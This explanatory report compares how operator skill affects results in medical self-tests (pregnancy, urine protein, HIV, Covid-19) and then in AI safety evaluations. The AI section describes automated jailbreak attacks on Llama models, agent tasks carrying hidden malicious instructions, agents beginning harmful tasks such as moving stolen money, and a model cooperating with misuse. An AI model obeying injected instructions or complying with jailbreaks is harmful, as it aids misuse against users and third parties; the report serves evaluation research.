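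Pike and Johnson, in *Effect of format on ability to conduct and interpret home pregnancy tests*, gave women all three formats to try at home. Contrary to the instructions, nine women held the strip in the urine stream and one held the cassette in it. The cassette gave 22.5% of users no result, compared with 3.6% for the strip and between 0% and 3.6% for the midstream sticks. A missing result is less dangerous than a wrong one, because the woman knows she needs another test. But the cassette's failures show that people who have never used a pipette can have a lot of trouble with it.

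### Faint lines

Pike and Johnson then studied how women read the results, separately from how they ran the tests. The women came to a study centre, where a coordinator ran six kits on urine samples with 0, 25 or 50 IU/L of hCG. The coordinator read each kit without knowing which sample was which, and one of the women read the same kit. Data were available from 111 women, none of whom had used a pregnancy test in the previous year. The percentages for positives and negatives below come from the published counts.

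| Kit | Coordinator's positives that the women also read as positive | Coordinator's negatives that the women also read as negative | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 96 of 223 (43%) | 101 of 110 (92%) | 59.1% |
| Cassette | 120 of 222 (54%) | 111 of 111 (100%) | 69.3% |
| Store-brand midstream stick | 94 of 216 (44%) | 110 of 117 (94%) | 61.2% |
| Clearblue Compact, a midstream stick | 142 of 223 (64%) | 110 of 110 (100%) | 75.6% |
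| Clearblue Plus, an "easy-use" midstream stick | 214 of 222 (96%) | 110 of 111 (99%) | 97.2% |
| Clearblue Digital | 218 of 219 (over 99%) | 109 of 110 (99%) | 99.3% |

Nearly all the disagreements were positives that the women missed or were unsure about. With the strip, they read 79 of the coordinator's positives as negative and answered "don't know" to another 48. The coordinator saw a line on the test for almost every sample that contained hormone, so the kits had worked. The women either did not see the line or did not think such a faint one counted.

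This is an operator effect in the strict sense, at least for the reading step, because only the reader changed while the kit and the urine stayed the same. The effect would turn the strip from an almost perfect test into one that misses more than half of pregnancies. However, levels of 25 and 50 IU/L are typical of days 11 and 12 of pregnancy, when lines are faintest. By day 21 the median level is about 2,700 IU/L, so a woman who tests then should have a much easier line to read.

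*Comparison of volunteers' experience of using, and accuracy of reading, different types* (2013), the journal version of the study, gives the best-known results in its abstract. Volunteers disagreed with the coordinator on 30% of cassette results and 40% of strip results, but on fewer than 3% for the digital and easy-use kits. The full table shows that the problem extends beyond the cassette and strip, which were designed for laboratories, to midstream sticks, which were designed for home use. The store-brand stick did worse than the cassette, and the ordinary Clearblue stick did only a little better.

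The study's funder had an interest in the result. SPD Development Company, which belongs to the maker of Clearblue, paid for the work and employed both Pike and Johnson. The two kits that did best were Clearblue products, and Pike and Johnson concluded that shops should not sell strips and cassettes to consumers. The blinded readings offer some protection against bias. Clearblue Compact's poor result also makes it less likely that the company arranged for its own brand to win, although the company would still profit if women moved to its easier kits.

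### Seeing the result one hopes for

Faint lines are enough to explain many errors without wishful reading. Pike and Johnson's volunteers missed more than half of the strip's positives, even though the urine was not their own and they had no reason to hope for either result. Doshi told the Los Angeles Times that "you can see into it what you want," and her worry that a woman's hopes could bias how she reads the test is still plausible.

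Users may feel more certain of a reading when it matches what they expect. In a later study, *Home pregnancy tests in the hands of the intended user*, 246 British women who already knew whether they were pregnant each tried four of seven European line tests at home. For every kit, more than 80% felt certain that they had read the result correctly. Many of the women then read the same kits at a study site, on samples whose contents they did not know, and only 44.1% felt certain for the kit that scored lowest. The researchers suggest that women at home had accepted any result that matched what they already knew.

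That explanation may be right, but the samples also differed. Half of those at the study site contained only 25 IU/L of hCG, which gives a faint line, whereas women who were not pregnant would have had no faint line to judge at home. The comparison also concerns the women's confidence, not their errors. To measure the effect of hope, a study would need to have women who want a positive result and women who want a negative one read identical faint lines, and none of these studies did that.

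### Kits that make the result clearer

A digital kit still contains a strip, but an optical sensor reads the line and a small screen displays "Pregnant" or "Not pregnant", so the user no longer has to decide whether a faint mark counts. In 2015 Johnson, Cushion and colleagues compared eight home kits on samples with 0, 15 and 25 IU/L. A technician and 72 volunteers read the results, and the researchers checked both sets of readings against what each maker claimed the kit could detect.

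The results separate failures of reading from failures of the kit:

- With Clearblue Digital and Clearblue Plus, the technician was right more than 90% of the time and the volunteers more than 95%.
- With Confirme Plus, David and Haus, the technician was again right more than 90% of the time, but the volunteers were right less than 75%. The kits worked and the volunteers could not read them reliably.
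- With Cyclotest Early and Femitest Jet Ultra, even the technician was right less than half the time, so the kits themselves had failed. The volunteers scored 33.0% and 39.4%.

The eighth kit, Predictor Early, fell in between, with the technician scoring about 80%. If the three concentrations were equally common, a kit that always looked negative would score 33%, because a third of the samples would contain no hormone. The volunteers scored 33.0% with Cyclotest Early, so it was probably almost useless to them for detecting pregnancy.

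Users can be certain of a wrong result. In *Comparison of accuracy and certainty of results of six home pregnancy tests* (2008), 120 women read kits that study staff had dipped in urine containing 25 IU/L of hCG. All of them read Clearblue's digital test correctly. For four line tests, between 65.8% and 87.5% of readings were correct. For the fifth, Predictor, only 8.3% of readings were correct, yet 87.5% of the women were certain or very certain of the result. A woman who is certain of a false negative has little reason to test again, while one who is unsure may do so.

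Line tests can also be easy to read. *Home pregnancy tests in the hands of the intended user* covered seven kits, all line tests, which volunteers read at the study site. Three kits met their makers' claims, with 99.8%, 100% and 97.6% of readings correct. The 97.6% was statistically compatible with the 99% claimed for that kit. For the other four, 95.9%, 92.5%, 89.0% and 81.6% of readings were correct.

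Half of these samples contained hormone and half did not, so accuracy was probably higher than sensitivity. If the volunteers read every negative correctly, an accuracy of 81.6% means they caught only about 63% of the positives. Technicians had dipped the kits, so the figures also exclude any mistakes women would make in collecting urine or timing the test. SPD funded this study too and employed all five researchers, so most of the evidence that better design helps comes from one company with products to sell.

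*The utility of six over-the-counter (home) pregnancy tests* (2011) is less flattering to Clearblue. It compared the digital and line versions of three brands on 120 pregnancies on the day of the missed period:

| Brand | Lowest hCG detected | Pregnancies caught by the line version | Pregnancies caught by the digital version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Response | 5.5 IU/L | 97% | 97% |
| EPT | 22 IU/L | 54% | 67% |
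| Clearblue | 22 IU/L | 64% | 54% |

The makers of all six kits claimed more than 99% accuracy. Digital displays did not consistently improve results, and the brands differed mainly in how little hormone they needed. This is compatible with SPD's studies, in which volunteers got near-perfect results with Clearblue Digital. Whenever they did so on a simple yes-or-no comparison, the samples contained at least 25 IU/L of the hormone, and many women have less than that on the day they first test. Digital kits can also malfunction. One from Testamed gave an error in 6 of 15 tests in Gnoth and Johnson's German check.

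Price limits the benefit further. Gnoth and Johnson found that digital tests were the most expensive, at about 11 and 15 euros each, while strips, cassettes and budget sticks were much cheaper. A woman who buys the cheapest kit today may therefore have as much trouble with faint lines as the 2013 volunteers did.

### How much of the old gap belonged to users

Doshi's split samples show roughly where the 20-percentage-point gap between the makers' claims and the women's results came from in the 1980s. Results in her laboratory were about 5 points below the claims, and they were another 15 points lower when women ran and read the tests at home.

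The day of testing probably explains a modest part of the total loss of accuracy. If all the women in Doshi's study had waited more than nine days after a missed period, and had done as well as those who did wait, overall accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. These points partly overlap with the 5 lost in the laboratory, because early samples are harder for everyone to test correctly. They may also overlap with the 15 lost at home, because a weak reaction is harder for an untrained person to read.

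Three quarters of the gap therefore arose when users did the tests themselves, but a much smaller share was necessarily their fault. Daviaud and colleagues attributed most of their volunteers' misses to the instructions. In Pike and Johnson's study, the same women testing the same hormone levels agreed with the coordinator on 59% of readings with one kit and 99% with another. A difference that large must come mainly from the kits' design. Better design would probably have eliminated more than half of Doshi's 15 points, though these later results can't establish the exact number because the ring tests of the 1980s had different weaknesses.

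With the best modern kits, reading errors are a minor problem, and most of the remaining false negatives come from testing before there is enough hormone to detect. A woman who gets a negative result on the first day of a missed period would gain more from testing again a week later than from having a technician read the strip.

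## How large is the gap in other medical self-tests?

The gap between untrained users and professionals varies widely across other self-tests. Some studies found no gap, but in one, more than half of the users could not get a valid result. The best evidence covers tests for HIV, Covid-19 and protein in urine. In much of this evidence, the users and the professionals tested different samples or even different people, so part of an apparent gap may be due to those differences rather than to skill.

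### Urine protein in pregnancy

Protein in a pregnant woman's urine can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that usually involves high blood pressure. The common first check is a dipstick that changes colour, read on a scale from negative through trace to 4+. For *Cross‐sectional diagnostic accuracy study of self‐testing for proteinuria during hypertensive pregnancies* (2022), Jakubowski, Stevens and colleagues recruited 345 women with high blood pressure or pre-eclampsia at three hospital sites. Each woman tested her own urine, following simple instructions. A health professional who did not know her result then tested the same urine with the same kind of dipstick, and a member of the study team tested it with a different brand, using an automated reader.

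Laboratory measurements for 335 of the women showed that 118 had too much protein. The women detected 84 of these cases (71%), the professionals 86 (73%) and the reader 92 (78%). But the reader also gave 36 false positives, compared with 25 for the women and 27 for the professionals. The women and the professionals each got 276 of the 335 results right, and the reader got 273. The reader probably detected more cases only because it had a lower threshold for a positive. The effectiveness score from the 1998 pregnancy-test review, which does not depend on the threshold, is about 1.6 for all three.

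The women's tests and the professionals' differed only in who did them, so comparing them measures the operator effect directly, and it is close to zero. The dipstick is still not a good test, since even the professionals missed more than a quarter of the cases. Most of the cases missed in both groups were only slightly above the laboratory cut-off, which suggests that the dipstick was the main limit on accuracy. The women tested only once, in a clinic, and did not have to decide what to do about the result, so they might do worse at home.

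### HIV

Rapid HIV tests look for antibodies in blood from a finger prick or in fluid swabbed from the gums. *Acceptability of HIV self-testing* (Krause, Subklew-Sehume and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two Spanish studies of finger-prick tests at mobile testing units. When staff demonstrated the procedure first, 206 of 208 people (99%) got a valid result, compared with 288 of 313 (92%) without the demonstration. In a 2007 study in Singapore, 54.4% of results were invalid, mostly because users could not transfer the blood properly with a capillary tube, a very thin tube that draws up a small amount of liquid.

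*Reliability of HIV rapid diagnostic tests for self-testing* (Figueroa, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies that compared self-testers with health workers. Raw agreement ranged from 85.4% to 100%, but raw agreement can make self-testing look more reliable than it is. If few of the people tested have HIV, two people who call every test negative will always agree and will nearly always be right. The review therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The pooled kappa was 0.98 when users had in-person help and 0.97 when they had only the manufacturer's instructions.

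Some studies had worse results than these averages. Kappa was only 0.47 in rural Zimbabwe, where the investigators blamed low literacy and wordy instructions. In one South African study, even health workers testing themselves missed three of nine positives. Two of the three missed tests had faint lines, which the instructions did not explain well enough.

Figueroa and colleagues also left invalid results out of their sensitivity and specificity figures. This makes little difference in most of the studies but a large one in the 2007 Singapore study, where they count 197 invalid results among 350 users (56.3%, slightly more than Krause and colleagues give). They list that study's sensitivity as 98.8%, calculated from 345 results. Only 153 users got a valid result, so that figure cannot be a measure of what users achieved on their own.

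A later study in Singapore got very different results. Ng, Chow and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and User-Acceptability of HIV Self-Testing*, gave 994 people a gum-swab test and a pictorial guide, with no spoken instructions. A health worker then repeated the test on each person. Only 3 of 986 self-tests were invalid, and self-testing detected 97.4% of the positives that the health worker's test detected.

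In that study the health worker read both tests, so the 97.4% measures only how well people carried out the test. Ng and colleagues checked reading separately, using three sample results. Participants read 96% of the positive samples correctly and mistook only 0.5% for negatives. Collecting the fluid was the bigger problem. Four of the five people with false negatives had collected it incorrectly. A common mistake was swabbing the lips instead of the gums.

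*Feasibility and robustness of an oral HIV self-test in a rural community* (Devillé and Tempelman, 2019) compared untrained and trained users of a gum-swab test in South Africa. The untrained users correctly identified 101 of 102 positives and all 1,241 negatives. These figures exclude another 48 tests (3.45%) that were invalid or that the user could not interpret.

Self-tests may be less accurate when nobody is watching. Figueroa and colleagues list two American trials of gum-swab HIV tests, both under the FDA's name. Users detected 470 of 480 positives (97.9%) when staff observed them, and 88 of 96 (91.7%) in a larger trial without observers. However, about half of the people in the observed trial already knew that they had HIV, so the lack of observers may not explain the difference.

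### Covid-19

Rapid Covid-19 tests use the same kind of strip as pregnancy tests. *Preliminary report from the Joint PHE Porton Down & University of Oxford* (2020) makes the same comparison. For that report, Public Health England and the University of Oxford evaluated the Innova test, a candidate for mass testing in Britain. In the published version, Peto (2021), in *COVID-19*, reports that laboratory scientists detected 156 of 198 infections (78.8%), trained health workers 156 of 223 (70.0%) and self-trained lay people 214 of 372 (57.5%). In the preliminary results, the figure for trained health workers was 73%, according to an expert reaction from the Science Media Centre, and many later accounts repeat the 73%.

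It is unclear how untrained the last group was. Peto calls them members of the public in one sentence and lay individuals "working at" a test centre in another, while The BMJ calls them self-trained staff. Staff would have had more practice than someone using a kit at home for the first time.

The three groups also tested different people, and the Innova test works much better on people who carry a lot of virus. Peto breaks down the two expert groups' results by viral load. Above 100,000 copies of viral RNA per millilitre, the scientists caught 95% of infections and the health workers 94%. Below that level, they caught 53% and 35%. If the scientists had kept their success rate at each viral load but tested people with the health workers' mix of loads, their sensitivity would have been about 78%. The difference in viral loads therefore explains only about one of the nine percentage points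 between the two groups. The scientists worked in a laboratory and the health workers at test centres, so the other eight points may not all come from a difference in skill.

There is no such breakdown for the self-trained group, and a different mix of viral loads could explain its entire shortfall. About 59% of the infected people whom the health workers tested were above 100,000 copies. If the figure was 38% in the self-trained group, testers as good as the health workers would have caught 57.5% of infections. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, because the experts' participants had first tested positive up to five days earlier. They may have been past their peak viral load and harder to detect than people arriving at a test centre.

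Differences of this size between groups are realistic. *Test performance of lateral flow rapid antigen tests for COVID-19*, a study of Welsh care-home staff without symptoms, reports a sensitivity of 25.65% for the Innova test. Katzenschlager, Brümmer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing SARS-CoV-2 antigen-detection rapid diagnostic tests*, pooled studies in which people took their own swabs and in some cases also ran the test. Sensitivity was 77.4% in people with symptoms and 38.1% in people without, a much larger difference than Peto found between scientists and lay people.

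*Diagnostic accuracy and feasibility of patient self-testing* (Lindner, Nikolai and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing self-tests with professional tests on the same 146 people in Berlin, although with separate swabs. Of 40 infections, the self-tests detected 33 (82.5%) and the professional tests 34 (85.0%). The patients often made mistakes, with 42% rubbing the swab too lightly and 27% putting too many drops on the test. One patient misread a positive result as negative.

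These mistakes may have done little harm because most infections were easy to detect. In Berlin, 29 of the 40 infected patients had at least 10 million viral copies per millilitre, compared with 31 of the 198 people in Peto's laboratory group. The small gap in Berlin is therefore consistent with a larger one among people with less virus.

Studies that compare only who takes the swab disagree on whether self-taken or professional swabs give higher sensitivity. The University of Washington's *Head-to-Head Comparison of SARS-CoV-2 Antigen-Detecting Rapid Test* (2020) summarises an earlier German study in which sensitivity was 74.4% with self-taken swabs and 79.5% with professional ones. These percentages fit 29 and 31 of 39 infections, a difference of two people. *A prospective diagnostic evaluation of accuracy of self-taken and healthcare worker-taken swabs* reports higher sensitivity with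 self-taken swabs, at 90.5%, than with health workers' swabs, at 78.3%. *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test* reports a sensitivity of 57% when patients or their caregivers did the test and 74% when health workers did. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

### What separates small gaps from large ones

The table gives the gap in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the untrained group did better.

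| Test and source | Groups compared | Same samples? | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine protein (Jakubowski and colleagues) | Pregnant women and professionals | Yes | Sensitivity 71% and 73% | 2 |
| HIV, gum swab (Ng and colleagues) | Untrained people and health workers | Same people, separate swabs | 97.4% of the health workers' positives caught | 2.6 |
| HIV, gum swab (Devillé and Tempelman) | Untrained and trained users | Same people, separate swabs | 99.0% of positives caught | 1 |
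| HIV, finger prick, Spain (Krause and colleagues) | Users without and with a demonstration | No, different people | Valid results 92% and 99% | 7 |
| HIV, finger prick, Singapore (Figueroa and colleagues) | Users alone | No comparison needed for invalid results | 56.3% invalid | More than half failed |
| Covid-19, Berlin (Lindner and colleagues) | Patients and professionals | Same people, separate swabs | Sensitivity 82.5% and 85.0% | 2.5 |
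| Covid-19, Innova (Peto) | Self-trained people and laboratory scientists | No, different people | Sensitivity 57.5% and 78.8% | 21.3 |
| Covid-19, swabbing only (*A prospective diagnostic evaluation*) | Self-taken and health workers' swabs | Separate swabs | Sensitivity 90.5% and 78.3% | −12.2 |

The results differ most clearly by how the sample is collected. The two Singapore studies drew on similar clinics in the same city, but one test required users to move blood through a capillary tube, while the other required only a gum swab. The number of steps seems to matter less than the difficulty of the hardest one. Ng and colleagues' guide divides the gum-swab test into 11 steps, while *Finger-Stick Whole Blood HIV-1/-2 Home-Use Tests Are More Sensitive than Oral Fluid-Based* counts four for the same product. However, as that title indicates, finger-prick tests detected more infections than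 gum-swab tests when trained staff ran both. A designer may have to choose between a test that works better when experts run it and one that more people can complete.

A demonstration helps most when a step is hard to describe in writing. Demonstration probably explains much of the difference between the Spanish groups, whose users found collecting the blood drops hardest. Across all the HIV studies, in-person help made almost no difference to kappa, perhaps because most of the tests were simple enough without it. Some good results also depend on help that a home user would not have. All 106 volunteers got a valid result with one French Covid-19 test, but *Evaluation of the Practicability of Biosynex Antigen Self-Test COVID-19 AG+* reports that about 15% needed spoken help to perform or interpret the test.

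Automatic reading helps only if people misread the test. It greatly improved agreement on faint pregnancy-test lines, but the automatic urine-protein reader was no more accurate overall than the women. Patients and doctors in Berlin read the Covid-19 tests almost identically, so a digital display could have corrected only one result among the 40 infections.

The share of borderline samples also affects the size of the gap. Peto's two expert groups performed almost equally on people with a lot of virus but differed more on people with less, just as users of pregnancy strips have most trouble with faint lines. Borderline samples do not always produce a gap, however. In the urine-protein study, the women and the professionals missed similar numbers of them.

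### What the spread can forecast

For a new home test with an easy sample and a clear result, we can reasonably expect most users to get a valid result, with sensitivity within about five percentage points of a professional's. The best comparisons in the table support this, but they probably somewhat overstate how well self-testing works, because researchers often watched the participants and the Berlin patients were young and well educated. A forecast for unsupervised use should allow for a larger loss, especially if many users will have weak samples.

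An average of the gaps would be a poor forecast, because the studies measured different things and nobody chose the tests at random. Even estimates for one kind of test differ. Katzenschlager and colleagues put the pooled sensitivity of Covid-19 self-testing at 66.1%, compared with 72.0% for professionals in an earlier review. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of self-performed SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen test*, estimated it at 77% from a different set of studies. The two self-testing estimates differ by about 11 percentage points, while the first comparison put self-testers only about 6 points below professionals.

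The product can also matter more than the user's training. In *Head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of saliva and nasal rapid antigen SARS-CoV-2*, untrained Dutch participants each used a nasal and a saliva Covid-19 test at home without supervision. The nasal test caught 68.9% of infections and the saliva test caught 46.7%.

Even knowing the product isn't always enough to predict its results. In Peto's evaluation, 16.8% of Innova tests failed to give a valid result at one secondary school, compared with 0.7% at three others. For a test unlike any of these, the range of results can't predict the size of the gap, or even show for certain that experts will do better. A forecast for Singapore's gum-swab test based on the country's finger-prick results would have been more than 500 invalid results among the 986 self-tests, but there were three. Measuring the gap requires a direct comparison,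 though the existing results can suggest what to examine first: the hardest step, the share of borderline cases and whether users can tell when a test has failed.

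## Does the result of an AI safety evaluation depend on who runs or reads it?

Specialist teams testing the same AI model have got scores several percentage points apart, partly because of software mistakes and partly because they made different choices. Graders can disagree even more about the same answers. It is less clear how untrained people would do, because the main joint exercises involved only specialists.

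### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. All three belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which ran the trial to learn how its members could test models jointly. The tests measured ability, not safety, but running a safety test involves much the same work.

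The first test consisted of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore first scored 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the logs together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs used different methods to pick the final answer out of the text. Singapore scored 96.2% after the corrections, and Britain scored 94.8%.

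Singapore's figure for wrong answers fell by about six percentage points, from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent errors had come from the test. If the wrong answers had been safety failures, the institute would have reported more than two and a half times the true number.

The second test used reading questions, some of which the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. The scores combine how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it included.

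| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, with extra time spent on improving them | 82.7 |

The teams wrote different prompts on purpose to see how much the wording mattered, so the 9.4-point spread doesn't measure how far apart careful teams' results would usually be.

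The American team's extra effort has no counterpart in pregnancy testing. A technician can avoid mistakes but cannot increase the amount of hormone in the urine, whereas a skilled evaluator can get a model to show more of its ability, which evaluators call elicitation. When the test is for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, an unskilled evaluator will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

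### Small settings in safety tests

Safety scores are just as sensitive. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put 100 harmful requests to a small Llama model. They used an automated attack that adds a string of characters to each request and keeps altering the string to make the model comply. Then they repeated the test with minor changes to the set-up:

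| Set-up | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template, with a strict filter on the attack's characters | 77% |
| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Filter from the attack's public code | 78% |
| Wider range of characters allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to save memory | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a system message contains the model's standing instructions. Beyer and colleagues consider all the set-ups with a system message reasonable, and their results range from 71% to 85%. Chance could explain part of that range, since there were only 100 requests, but it can hardly explain the drop to 47% without a system message. A team that left out the system message would have reported a much safer model.

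An invisible character can change the result almost as much. In a test on an older Llama model, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests when the software allowed for a blank-space marker that the model puts at the start of each reply, and on 63% when the software ignored the marker. The mistake isn't visible in the printed answers, so even an expert could easily conclude that the model had resisted the attack.

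Evaluators also have to choose a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next word. Most tests of resistance to attack turn this randomness off, but public chatbots normally leave it on. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model can look safe in such a test and still give harmful answers a significant share of the time when people use it.

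Evaluators also have no agreed standard for answer length. Some stop the model after a fixed amount of text, while others let it finish. A model sometimes starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses, so a grader who sees only the opening may reach a different verdict from one who sees the whole answer.

Settings do not always make this much difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, in which British, European and Australian teams started from a common set-up and changed one thing at a time. They gave two models 119 hacking exercises, 40 from a hard set and 79 from an easier one. Rewording the models' instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of their tools, perhaps because the remaining tools could do much the same work. Raising the temperature reduced one model's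 success but not the other's, and doubling the amount of text they could use barely helped. Which set the exercises came from made the largest difference.

South Korea's institute varied the temperature in a separate set of safety tasks and found no significant effect there either.

These results are compatible with the 2024 trial, where the large differences came from software and prompts that the teams had prepared separately. Starting with the same code and settings removes most of the ways teams could differ by accident. But someone still has to choose the test, and in the hacking exercises that choice mattered more than any of the settings.

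### Ruling out chance

Seah and colleagues had each model attempt every hacking exercise ten times with the same settings. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier set, and the other model did so for 39. Two equally competent teams that tried each exercise once would probably have reported different lists of successes.

Before blaming an operator for a different result, it is therefore necessary to ask how large a difference chance could produce. Suppose two teams each put 200 prompts to the same model. One finds 6 failures (3%) and the other 14 (7%), so the second team's failure rate is more than twice the first's. The usual test for a real difference goes as follows:

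- Together the teams found 20 failures in 400 answers, a rate of 5%.
- If 5% is the true rate for both, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.022.
- The observed difference is 0.04, which is about 1.8 standard errors (z ≈ 1.8).

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if z is at least 1.96, and this one falls short. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, or about 11% by an exact calculation that suits small numbers better. The two teams may well have done equally good work, but the result doesn't prove it, because a test this small could easily miss a real difference. If the true rates were 3% and 7%, each team would need about 470 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

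If both teams used the same 200 prompts, they can learn more by comparing the answers one prompt at a time. Suppose the first team recorded failures on 6 prompts, and the second team recorded failures on those 6 and 8 others. In all 8 disagreements, only the second team saw a failure. A split that one-sided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, as often as a coin lands on the same side eight times in a row. If the two lists of failures had no prompt in common, the 20 disagreements would split 14 to 6, which could plausibly be due to chance.

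Few published safety tests are large enough to show whether the result depends on who runs or reads them. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, that some researchers use as few as 40 of these, and that papers rarely state the uncertainty in their results. They acknowledge that small tests can still be useful, because strong attacks are expensive to run and a large effect can be detected even in a small sample.

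### Graders who disagree

The choice of grader can change a score more than most settings do. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the network's second joint exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents rather than conversation, and examined how well AI models can grade them. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in the material, or were easy to carry out unsafely. Two AI models and human annotators then judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

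One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts, which the humans called malicious and the AI graders called benign. They also describe agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed these agents for starting the task, but some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished it.

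The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, so a team that relied on them would usually have reported the agents as safer. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the humans.

Human grading is not a perfect standard either. The annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record of an agent's actions, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Two sensible people could disagree, for example, about whether it is safe to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), in a follow-up joint test on leaks of sensitive data, also suggest that differing opinions about a task may cause inconsistent grading. Such disagreement would remain even if both graders were highly trained.

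If one grader were always stricter than another by the same amount, the two would rank models in the same order. Beyer and colleagues had two common AI graders judge about 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the graders varied by up to 25 percentage points between attacks and up to 24 between models, so changing the grader could change which model looks safer. At least one grader was often wrong, but identifying which one would require human verdicts.

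In a smaller example, both an automatic grader and people judged two models' answers to 313 harmful requests. The automatic grader rated 274 of the answers from OpenAI's o1 as safe (87.5%) and 247 of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.9%), a highly significant difference (z ≈ 2.9). When people graded the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (z ≈ 0.9). The automatic grader had underrated both models, but Claude by much more. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automatic counts by measuring a published chart, so the counts may be slightly off, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

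*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automatic graders. It tests four of them on 2,746 answers, half of which people had labelled harmful, and finds that on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. But these answers were unusually hard to grade. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals, the easy cases. Automatic graders should do much better on an ordinary mixture of answers.

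But errors on hard cases can distort a result, especially when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a grader has a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and the model never gives a harmful one. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one attempt, 54% after 15 and 92% after 50. With 50 attempts, an evaluator who counts any flagged answer as a successful attack would conclude that the attack nearly always works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines one method that makes up to 10,000 attempts for each request.

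AI graders may also respond to tone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 of them and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently less affected than smaller ones. Combining several models' verdicts helped, but apologetic wording still affected even the best panels. A model that apologises while giving harmful help might therefore get a better safety score than one that gives the same help bluntly.

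### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Because each company used its own tests, the exchange did not show whether two teams get the same result when they run one test on one model. OpenAI (2025) warns that its results do not allow exact comparisons, partly because each company knows its own models much better than the other's.

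The exchange does show how much a result depends on the evaluator's choice of test and settings. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), Anthropic's Claude models generally did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, though, Claude did as well as o3 after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. In another, Claude was less safe when it reasoned before answering, so an evaluator who kept the default setting could have reached a different result.

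Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports the results of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's models. Anthropic also found o3 the most robust of these models, but it found o4-mini more willing to cooperate with misuse. So o4-mini looked fairly strong in OpenAI's tests and weak in Anthropic's. Both findings can be right, because resisting a trick is different from refusing a plain request.

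A company's tests may also favour other companies' models. For one test, OpenAI's staff had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and the company then replayed them unchanged to Claude. Claude did very well, but a team that had spent the same time looking for Claude's own weaknesses might have found a higher failure rate.

### What packaged software leaves to the operator

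A lay operator should arguably do about as well as an expert on some AI evaluations. If a specialist packages the prompts, settings and grader as one program, the operator only has to start it. Unlike someone using a home pregnancy test, the operator doesn't have to collect urine or interpret a faint line. *Best Practice* (2026), the advice to outside evaluators from the renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends standard software because it reduces the mistakes people make when they write their own. OpenAI found the tests in the 2025 exchange straightforward to run overall, although its staff were not lay operators.

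An evaluation program can still go wrong without the operator noticing. A missing control line shows that a pregnancy test has failed, but an evaluation that cuts off the model's answers too early still produces a believable percentage. Singapore's institute had experts and suitable software when this happened in 2024, and the error was found because two other institutes had run the same test. A company working alone would have no other result to compare with its own unless it looked up the developer's published score.

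The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that comparison because the company hosting a model may run a compressed version or limit how much text it can take in. It also advises evaluators to read the model's answers, particularly the failures and anything odd, because the model may have misunderstood the question or found the solution online. Someone who has never seen a normal set of answers will have trouble telling when something is odd.

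Adapting a test takes more skill than running it. If an evaluator keeps rewriting the prompts until the score improves, and then reports that score, the prompts may work only on those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and a beginner who doesn't know to set some questions aside could make it even with the best software. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and the rest, which the evaluator has not seen, for the final score.

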